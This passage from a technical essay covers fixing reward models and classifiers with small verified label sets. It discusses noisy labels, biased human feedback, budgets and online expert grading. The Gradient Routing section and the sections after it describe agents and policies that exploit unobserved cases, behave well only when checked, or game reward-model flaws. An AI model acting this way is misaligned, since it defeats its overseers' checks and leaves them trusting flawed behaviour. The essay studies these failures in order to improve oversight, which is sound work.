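| 10% | 72.9% | 56.5% | 89.4% | 66.9% | 74.8% | 87.6% |
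| 20% | 54.3% | 6.0% | 87.9% | 59.5% | 24.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 2.7% | 85.3% | 54.8% | 15.1% | 78.2% |

LaBonte and colleagues' method of refitting the last layer on disagreements between two networks also collapsed, falling to 14.7% on Waterbirds at 20% noise.

Random errors do so much harm because landbirds on land far outnumber waterbirds on land. At 10% noise, about 350 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird", compared with about 50 real waterbirds on land that keep the right label. If a method emphasises images labelled "waterbird" with a land background, about 87% of the images it emphasises will therefore be mislabelled. POTER gives these mislabelled landbirds little weight because their features remain far from those of the verified waterbirds, even though both have land backgrounds.

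#### Errors only in the minority groups

Jo and colleagues tested concentrated noise at rates from 10% to 60%, with only the highest rate above one half. In these tests, they compared POTER only with KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using each example's nearest neighbours and then refits the last layer. They did not test group DRO, Just Train Twice or any other loss-based method under this kind of noise.

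| Minority labels flipped | KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | KNN-RAD, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

Correcting a label by its neighbours fails when most similar examples also have the wrong label, because the correction then preserves the mistake. A majority vote of overseers fails for the same reason when the same appearance misleads them all.

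POTER can keep working above 50% noise because it gives minority examples different weights. A mislabelled waterbird on land has the label "landbird", which matches its background. POTER compares it with verified landbirds on water and gives it little weight because it is far from them. At 60% noise, about 96 of the 240 minority images in the Waterbirds training set still have correct labels, and these should get the extra weight.

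The same reasoning shows why this test is easier than oversight. Since every label outside the minority groups is correct, any label that conflicts with the background must be correct. If an overseer also mislabelled 2% of the landbirds on land, there would be about 70 false waterbirds on land and, at 60% noise, only about 22 true ones. None of these experiments combines the two kinds of error. POTER used only minority examples as its reference set for concentrated errors, but equal numbers of typical and minority examples within each class for symmetric errors. A developer facing both kinds would have to choose a reference set without knowing which is better.

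The trusted set was also generous, with 599 minority images to the training data's 240. Two other tests used clean training labels. In one, a tenth of those 599 images still gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.8%. In the other, Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels, so that about 60% of the reference "waterbirds" were really landbirds, and accuracy fell to 82.5%. Occasional expert mistakes therefore need not ruin the method. However, the researchers say that entirely missing groups are an open problem, and a trusted set of easy cases would be missing the misleading ones.

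It is also unclear how well the advantage carries over to text. On CivilComments with 30% symmetric noise, POTER reached 63.1%, while a loss-based last-layer method reached 63.3%. The main imbalance in that dataset is between toxic and non-toxic comments, so it is a weak test of reliance on a shortcut. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) is closer to oversight. It weights preference data for reward models towards a small target set, such as 3,000 comparisons on expert-level prompts. The cheap labels come from a language model that agrees with the human labels 68% of the time. But the target labels are people's ordinary preferences, so they would not reveal the cases that fool people.

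### The limits of removing wrong labels

The earlier comparison between a truth predictor and an appearance predictor shows how far weighting can go. Let $v$ be the weight on misleading cases with correct labels and $u$ the weight on those with wrong labels. Truth has the lower loss if

$$\pi\big[v(1-\varepsilon) - u\varepsilon\big] > c$$

A perfect weighting method would set $u$ to zero. The table keeps π = 0.05 and $c$ = 0.08.

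| Overseer error rate on misleading cases (ε) | Weight needed if all misleading cases get the same | Weight needed if wrong labels get none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | No weight is enough | 4 |
| 0.9 | No weight is enough | 16 |
| 1 | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |

Removing wrong labels therefore works beyond the threshold at ε = 0.5, which is consistent with POTER's results at 60%. But the model learns nothing from an answer with zero weight. If nobody spots a certain kind of fabricated citation, the cheap set has no correct labels for it and weighting can't help.

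Relabelling would reduce ε to zero if the developer replaced every wrong label with the right one, and a weight above 1.6 would then be enough whatever the original rate. But the developer must know which labels to change, which amounts to predicting when the overseer is fooled. Mistakenly changing a correct label is also worse than removing it, because the change adds an error while removal only loses information.

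### Correcting for the overseer's error rates

A developer can try to correct labels on average without identifying the wrong ones. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) describes gold loss correction, which needs correct class labels on the trusted set but no group labels:

1. Train a classifier on the cheap labels, so that it predicts what label an example would get.
2. Average its predictions over the trusted examples in each true class. The result is a corruption matrix, a table of how often each class gets each label.
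3. Train a new classifier to predict the true class. On cheap examples, pass its predictions through the matrix before comparing them with the labels. On trusted examples, compare them with the true labels directly.

With two classes, let $p$ be the probability that an answer is good, $a$ the rate at which good answers get the label "good", and $b$ the rate at which bad answers get it. Then

$$P(\text{labelled good}) = ap + b(1-p)$$

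In the batch of 1,000 answers, $a$ is 595 out of 610, or 97.5%, and $b$ is 43 out of 390, or 11%. If a model sees only whether an answer looks good, the correction raises its confidence in the answers that do, when it should lower it. The overseer approved 624 of the 640 answers that look good, also 97.5%, and solving for $p$ gives almost 100%. The true share of good answers among them is 93.75%.

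The matrix fails because it averages over all bad answers, when the overseer approves 2% of those that look bad and 90% of those that look good. With separate rates for answers that look good, where $a$ is 98% and $b$ is 90%, the equation gives the correct 93.75%. But these two rates are so close that an error of one percentage point in the predicted approval rate changes $p$ by 12.5 points. If they were equal, the cheap labels could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones among those that look good, and no correction could fix that.

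*CleanRM* (2026) likewise criticizes standard methods for noisy labels because they generally assume one error rate for all examples, whereas errors in human feedback vary from one comparison to the next. According to the paper, learning an accurate reward model from such feedback and a few clean labels is an open problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an older correction based on a matrix of error rates helped only slightly when researchers flipped preference labels. The reward model's mean squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.080 on one dataset, from 0.120 to 0.117 on another and from 0.089 to 0.083 on a third.

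### Finding biased human feedback

Influence functions can also help identify individual labels to change. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on 15,000 human comparisons. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response, and in another 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. They estimated how each comparison affected the loss on a trusted set and flagged those that raised it most.

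The trusted sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response and 171 in which they preferred the less sycophantic one. The researchers filtered these from existing human labels rather than obtaining them through expensive checking. The method ranked a random flipped label above a random unflipped one 80.0% of the time for length and 71.1% for sycophancy. The best of the other scoring methods reached 61.6% and 58.5%. About 50 trusted comparisons for length and 100 for sycophancy gave most of the benefit.

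The choice of trusted comparisons mattered more than their number. When all of them favoured the longer response, the figure for length fell to 20.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If length is the misleading feature, such a trusted set contains only easy cases, where the longer response is the better one. Influence functions then flag correct labels on misleading cases as harmful and biased labels as helpful. A trusted set from a different dataset gave 62.0%, even though it also favoured shorter responses.

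Min and colleagues also flipped the labels they had flagged and retrained the reward model. The table gives its accuracy on four sets of comparisons.

| Training labels | Shorter is better | Longer is better | Less sycophantic is better | More sycophantic is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With added bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| As many flagged labels flipped as they had corrupted | 59.4% | 40.8% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
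| 1.5 times as many flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original human labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

The gains on shorter and less sycophantic responses are probably overstated, because the researchers used the same comparisons to choose which labels to flip. Part of the improvement may also come from a new bias towards short answers. Every trusted comparison in the length experiment favoured the shorter response, so a model that always picks the shorter answer would fit them all. Accuracy fell where the longer response was better, and across both sets of length comparisons it rose only from 47% to 49%, no better than guessing.

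A test on the original labels is more encouraging. Four people, two of whom wrote the study, judged comparisons without seeing the recorded choice. They disagreed with the label on 47 of the 100 comparisons that the length method flagged most strongly, and on 13 of 100 random ones. For sycophancy, the numbers were 55 and 33. But they agreed with the label on 38 of the 100 flagged for length, so automatically flipping all the flagged labels would introduce almost as many errors as it fixed. Having experts check the flagged comparisons would work better, and would find errors about 3.6 times as fast as checking random ones.

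In a simulation, Min and colleagues used 432 expert-labelled comparisons to adjust a non-expert's judgements on 8,218 other comparisons. This raised the non-expert's agreement with the expert by 15.8 percentage points, from about 73%. The simulated expert and non-expert saw the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and differed only in how much weight they gave each. In Lang and Forré's terms, they had different values but the same beliefs, so the simulation doesn't cover an overseer who mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one.

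*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human verification with automatic selection in a larger pipeline. Human annotators verify a "gold" set of preferences under a strict protocol, and language models use it to label a larger "silver" set. New rounds of annotation concentrate on comparisons that resemble the reward model's errors or on which it has low confidence. A reward model trained only on the gold data then helps select examples from a much larger pool by checking whether its predictions agree with their labels. This check misses misleading cases where the label and the gold model both favour the more polished answer, so the gold set has to include enough such cases to teach the model not to rely on polish.

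## How many verified examples are needed and how long they stay useful

Misleading cases are rare, so experts who check a random sample spend most of their time confirming ordinary answers. If a fraction $\pi$ of cases is misleading, finding $k$ of them takes $k/\pi$ checks on average, and the chance that $n$ checks find none is $(1-\pi)^n$.

| Misleading share (π) | Average checks to find 100 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Chance that 300 checks find none |
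|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 59 | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 2,995 | 74.1% |

If each check takes 15 minutes, the shortest reading time estimated earlier for a long passage, then 2,000 checks take 500 hours and 100,000 take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

A hundred misleading cases is a modest target. The smallest held-out groups used for last-layer retraining had 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA, and the developer also needs cases for testing. With 50 test cases and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

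Whatever the total, the sample may also miss some kinds of misleading answer. Suppose 5% of answers are misleading, split equally among ten kinds, such as those with invented citations or skipped steps in a proof. Each kind then makes up 0.5% of answers. A sample of 300 answers has a 22% chance of missing any particular kind, so on average it misses about two of the ten.

Checking only the answers that look good slightly reduces the number of checks needed. In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, 40 were bad but looked good. At that rate, experts need to check 2,500 random answers to find 100 such cases, or 1,600 if they skip every answer that looks bad.

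### Searching for likely cases

A targeted search can greatly reduce the number of checks. If it flags a share $F$ of all answers, and these include a share $K$ of the misleading ones, then the misleading share among flagged answers is $\pi K/F$. For example, a search might flag 10% of answers and catch 60% of the misleading ones. At π = 5%, 30% of the flagged answers are then misleading, and experts find 100 cases in about 330 checks instead of 2,000. At π = 0.1%, they still need almost 17,000 checks.

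One common signal is the model's own uncertainty, where the developer sends experts the answers that the model rates closest to 50% likely to be good. But a reward model that relies on appearance gives a polished wrong answer a high probability of being good, so that answer goes to the bottom of the list. If the flagged 10% of answers contain only 2% of the misleading cases, then 1% of the answers experts check are misleading, one-fifth the rate they would find by checking at random.

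Disagreement between overseers is another signal that a case may be misleading. Suppose that two overseers each misjudge 90% of misleading cases and 2% of ordinary ones, all independently. They disagree on 18% of misleading cases and about 4% of ordinary ones. At π = 5%, almost a fifth of their disagreements are misleading cases, so experts need to check about 510 disagreements to find 100 misleading cases. If the same appearances fool both overseers, so that they disagree on only 2% of misleading cases, the number of checks rises to about 3,800. In either case, the search finds only misleading cases that one overseer judged correctly and misses those that fool both.

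A developer can use targeted search to collect examples of misleading answers and random checks to estimate how many the search misses. If experts check 300 random answers that the search did not flag and find none misleading, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of unflagged answers are misleading.

### Dividing a budget between cheap and reliable labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how best to spend a fixed labelling budget. They priced a high-quality label at one dollar and, in their main experiments, a weak label at ten cents. These prices only express relative cost, and a real expert check could cost far more than a dollar.

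The tasks are yes-or-no versions of standard language benchmarks, such as questions about science or social situations. The main procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 true labels, and use its predictions as weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on weak labels until its performance on validation data stops improving.
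3. Continue fine-tuning the larger model on a separate set of high-quality labels.

Mallen and Belrose varied the budget and how it was split between steps 2 and 3. On average across five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of up to 64 dollars, because even these labels were too few to train the model fully. A mixture of weak and high-quality labels worked best from 256 to 512 dollars, and high-quality labels alone worked best from 1,024 dollars up.

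The next table gives average accuracy on three of the tasks. Uncertainty sampling chooses the examples for step 3 based on how uncertain the model is after step 2. In the last column, each prompt also includes two examples with weak labels.

| Budget (dollars) | Best share of weak labels in the basic procedure | Basic procedure | With uncertainty sampling | With examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
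| 17 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% | 88% |

If 90% of the labels are weak, a budget of 257 dollars buys roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 high-quality ones, with about half the money going to each type. At 1,025 dollars, only about 4% of the money goes to weak labels.

Uncertainty sampling could make a difference only at the two budgets where the best mixture included both kinds of label. It gained 2 points at one and nothing at the other, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points across three runs. Mallen and Belrose add that labelling cannot start until the first stage of training ends, and that searching for uncertain examples may take extra resources.

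Larger models seem to need fewer reliable labels. On a version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, between 256 and 1,024 high-quality labels were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but not reliably in the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, but this result is harder to compare because OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the model's earlier training may both have helped.

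These results suggest that a small number of labels can be enough to draw out something a model already knows. They are weaker evidence about misleading cases, because the weak labels contain a small model's ordinary mistakes, and Mallen and Belrose did not design them to be wrong wherever an answer looks better than it is. The 135 high-quality labels in the mixed regime would include about seven misleading cases at π = 5%, and one or two at 1%. A model could fail on all such cases and still have an average accuracy of 79%.

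### When a model can tell which cases get checked

Verified examples are less useful if the model can recognise them, because it can then learn to behave well only when someone is checking. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tests this problem with an agent that moves around a simulated grid of 25 squares, one of which holds a diamond and another a ghost. The agent should go to the diamond and avoid the ghost, and an episode ends when it reaches either.

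The trainer can see which target the agent reached only if that square is under oversight, which happens at random with a fixed probability. The simplest baseline gives the agent a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other target, so reaching an unobserved ghost is a misleading case that earns full reward. The agent knows which squares are under oversight, and the baseline agent learned to avoid observed ghosts and go to unobserved ones when they were nearby.

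Gradient routing uses the same observations differently. The agent's network has two modules and a gate that mixes their outputs. When the trainer sees that the agent reached a diamond, the update changes the first module but not the second, and trains the gate to use the first. When the trainer sees that it reached a ghost, the update does the reverse. Unobserved episodes update the whole network. After training, the developer runs only the first module.

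With 1% oversight, the diamond module outperformed both the baseline and an agent trained only on observed episodes. With 5%, it did about as well as those two agents did with six times as much oversight. The researchers suggest that a module trained on a few observed cases starts to handle similar unobserved ones, so the rest of the network has less need to learn them.

But 1% still meant checking about 100,000 episodes. Training ran for 328 million steps and no episode lasted more than 32, so there were over 10 million episodes in total. The researchers also call the setting simplistic and narrow, and note that the method requires the agent to behave coherently after the developer removes part of its network.

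A later reproduction found that a simple form of regularisation brings the baseline close to gradient routing. The baseline agent improves at first, then gets worse as it learns to exploit unobserved episodes, so the developer sets aside some of the observed episodes, for instance half, and keeps the version of the agent that does best on them. With 1% oversight and eight runs per method, this did slightly worse than gradient routing. At other oversight levels the two were mostly about equal, although that comparison relied on values read off the original graph.

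Early stopping can catch this kind of exploitation in general only if the agent cannot tell that the test episodes are observed. Otherwise it could score well on them and still go to ghosts elsewhere. The same applies to a language model that can tell an expert's test questions from ordinary requests. But if the test is sound, a developer may gain as much from using some verified examples to decide when to stop training as from training on all of them.

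### Why a trusted set ages

The label on a verified answer stays correct, but the answers that need checking change once a developer trains a policy against a repaired reward model. The policy then produces responses that score well under the new reward, including any misleading ones that the repair missed.

Suppose the repaired model still scores one kind of flawed response above everything else. If the policy generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score, it will return a flawed response of that kind whenever it generates at least one.

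| Share of responses with the flaw | After choosing the best of 16 | After choosing the best of 64 | After choosing the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 47.4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 63.2% |

A flaw that affects one response in a thousand would probably escape a random check of 300. It could still dominate the output after strong selection for high reward scores, if the reward model scored responses with that flaw above all others. Real reward models rarely favor one flaw that strongly. Reinforcement learning can also make such a flaw much more common, because it increases the share of high-scoring responses at every step.

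### Updating the reward model during training

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested a remedy in which an expert keeps grading the policy's latest responses. In one setting, the language model Qwen3 8B writes short stories and Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, acts as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 plans experiments for AI safety research and Claude Opus 4.5 is the expert. The expert gives a response detailed written feedback and a score out of 100.

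The reward model starts as a copy of the same model as the policy. The most successful method fine-tunes it as follows:

1. Train the reward model to reproduce the expert's feedback and scores for the untrained policy's responses.
2. Train the policy against the reward model for a few hundred steps.
3. Collect the expert's feedback on the policy's new responses, and fine-tune the reward model on it.
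4. Return to step 2 with the current policy.

Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 grades. This training raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of this gain the policy achieved with fewer grades.

| Policy | Expert grades at the start | Grades added per update | Training steps between updates | Share of the gain |
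|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

When the reward model had only a grading prompt and no training on expert feedback, the policies achieved 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans. In both cases, the expert's score rose and then fell within a few hundred steps, while the reward model's score kept rising.

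A further experiment on stories separates the effect of fresh feedback from that of longer training. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch against the reward model from each successive round. The reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on responses close to the untrained policy's, but the later models agreed better on responses produced after several hundred training steps. Policies trained against the second- and third-round models achieved the full gain. The policy trained against the first-round model, which was trained only on the untrained policy's responses, did not. The later models were also trained on more feedback, so freshness may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test set collected before policy training would have shown little difference between the three reward models.

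The form of the feedback also mattered. A reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores, for as many responses as the largest story run used, began to mislead the policy within 200 steps of every update. In a separate test, written feedback alone worked as well as written feedback with scores. These results suggest that experts labeling a trusted set should record why an answer is wrong as well as their verdict.

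Updating the reward model through its prompt took fewer resources but was much less effective. Ye and Benton had the expert model turn its feedback into grading instructions for the reward model. With about 3,000 expert grades, this achieved up to 35% of the gain for stories and about 35% for research plans, where it did no better than the original grading prompt.

Targeted selection did not help in these prompt-based experiments. On stories, Ye and Benton compared randomly chosen responses, responses whose grades varied most when the reward model graded them repeatedly, and responses on which the model disagreed most with the expert. None of the three led to better agreement with the expert. This is a weak test, since each prompt could include only five to ten examples and the researchers chose them from a pool of about 100. Still, the result adds to the evidence from Mallen and Belrose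 that the gains from such selection can be small.

The expert also checked for decline during training, grading 100 new responses after every 50 steps in the prompt-based runs. A sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance of missing a flaw present in 5% of responses, but a 37% chance of missing one present in 1%. Frequent small checks can catch a flaw that is spreading quickly, though they may miss it while it is still rare.

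These results are limited evidence about human oversight because the expert was a language model, each method had only one or two runs, and success meant a higher score from the same expert. If the expert had a blind spot, the policy could exploit it and the evaluation would not detect this. The method also used thousands of grades, far more than the few hundred examples that last-layer retraining needs on images. But Ye and Benton were teaching a reward model to judge quality in general, which may take more feedback than correcting a few specific errors.

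### When fixing one bias worsens something else

A repair can also change which flaw the policy exploits. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by adding a penalty for length to a reward model's score:

$$\text{new reward} = \text{original reward} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps with reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model. The table gives averages over four runs for each value of λ. Open-question accuracy is measured on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and stated confidence is the probability the model gave that its answer was right.

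| Length penalty (λ) | Response length (tokens) | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-question accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 60% | 56% | 81% |
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But at λ = 8, accuracy on open questions was 15 points lower than without the penalty, while confidence was 4 points higher. Training without the penalty did not lower accuracy or raise confidence. The model's tendency to abandon correct answers when a user objected, a form of sycophancy, did not change significantly.

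Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure on length moved to confidence, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models favour confident wording. They did not directly measure whether the policy's reward came to depend more on confidence, and most of the growing gap between confidence and accuracy came from lower accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a repair can damage something it didn't target, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. It used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for open-question accuracy at λ = 8 was wide, from 29% to 52%.

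They also prove that a fixed test set can't reveal whether such a repair will succeed. A simplified version of the proof gives each response three normally distributed features: length, confidence and true quality. The original reward adds all three, and the repair removes length. Let $\Sigma_{12}$ be the covariance between length and confidence in the starting policy's responses, and $\Sigma_{13}$ the covariance between length and quality. After training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy, the repair changes the averages by

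$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}$$

When β = 1, removing length from the reward raises average quality by 0.5 if the policy's longer responses tend to be worse ($\Sigma_{13}$ = −0.5), but lowers it by 0.5 if they tend to be better ($\Sigma_{13}$ = 0.5). A test set of responses from another source is the same in both cases, even if it records the true quality of every response.

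The developer can tell these outcomes apart by training one policy with the repair and one without, then comparing their responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, and repeating the test with at least two different starting policies. The test covers only the features someone thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning, and found that no paper reported enough evidence to rule out a new problem elsewhere.

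Testing a reward model by picking the best of several responses takes less compute than training a policy. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published remedies for length bias this way, with five reward models and 64 responses per prompt. The first remedy subtracts the part of each score that length predicts. Across all responses to a set of general instructions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best response compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

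The second remedy removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's final hidden state. For a linear head, this is equivalent to changing the head's weights, so this remedy is more similar to last-layer retraining than the first is. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models. For four of them, the responses selected by the modified model also beat those selected by the original, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% after controlling for length. For the fifth, the win rate was 46.2%.

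A developer who has refitted a reward model's head could run the same comparison, have experts check a random sample of the selected responses, and add the misleading ones to the trusted set. These new examples would come from the part of the distribution that the policy is about to shift toward, which the original random sample may have barely covered.
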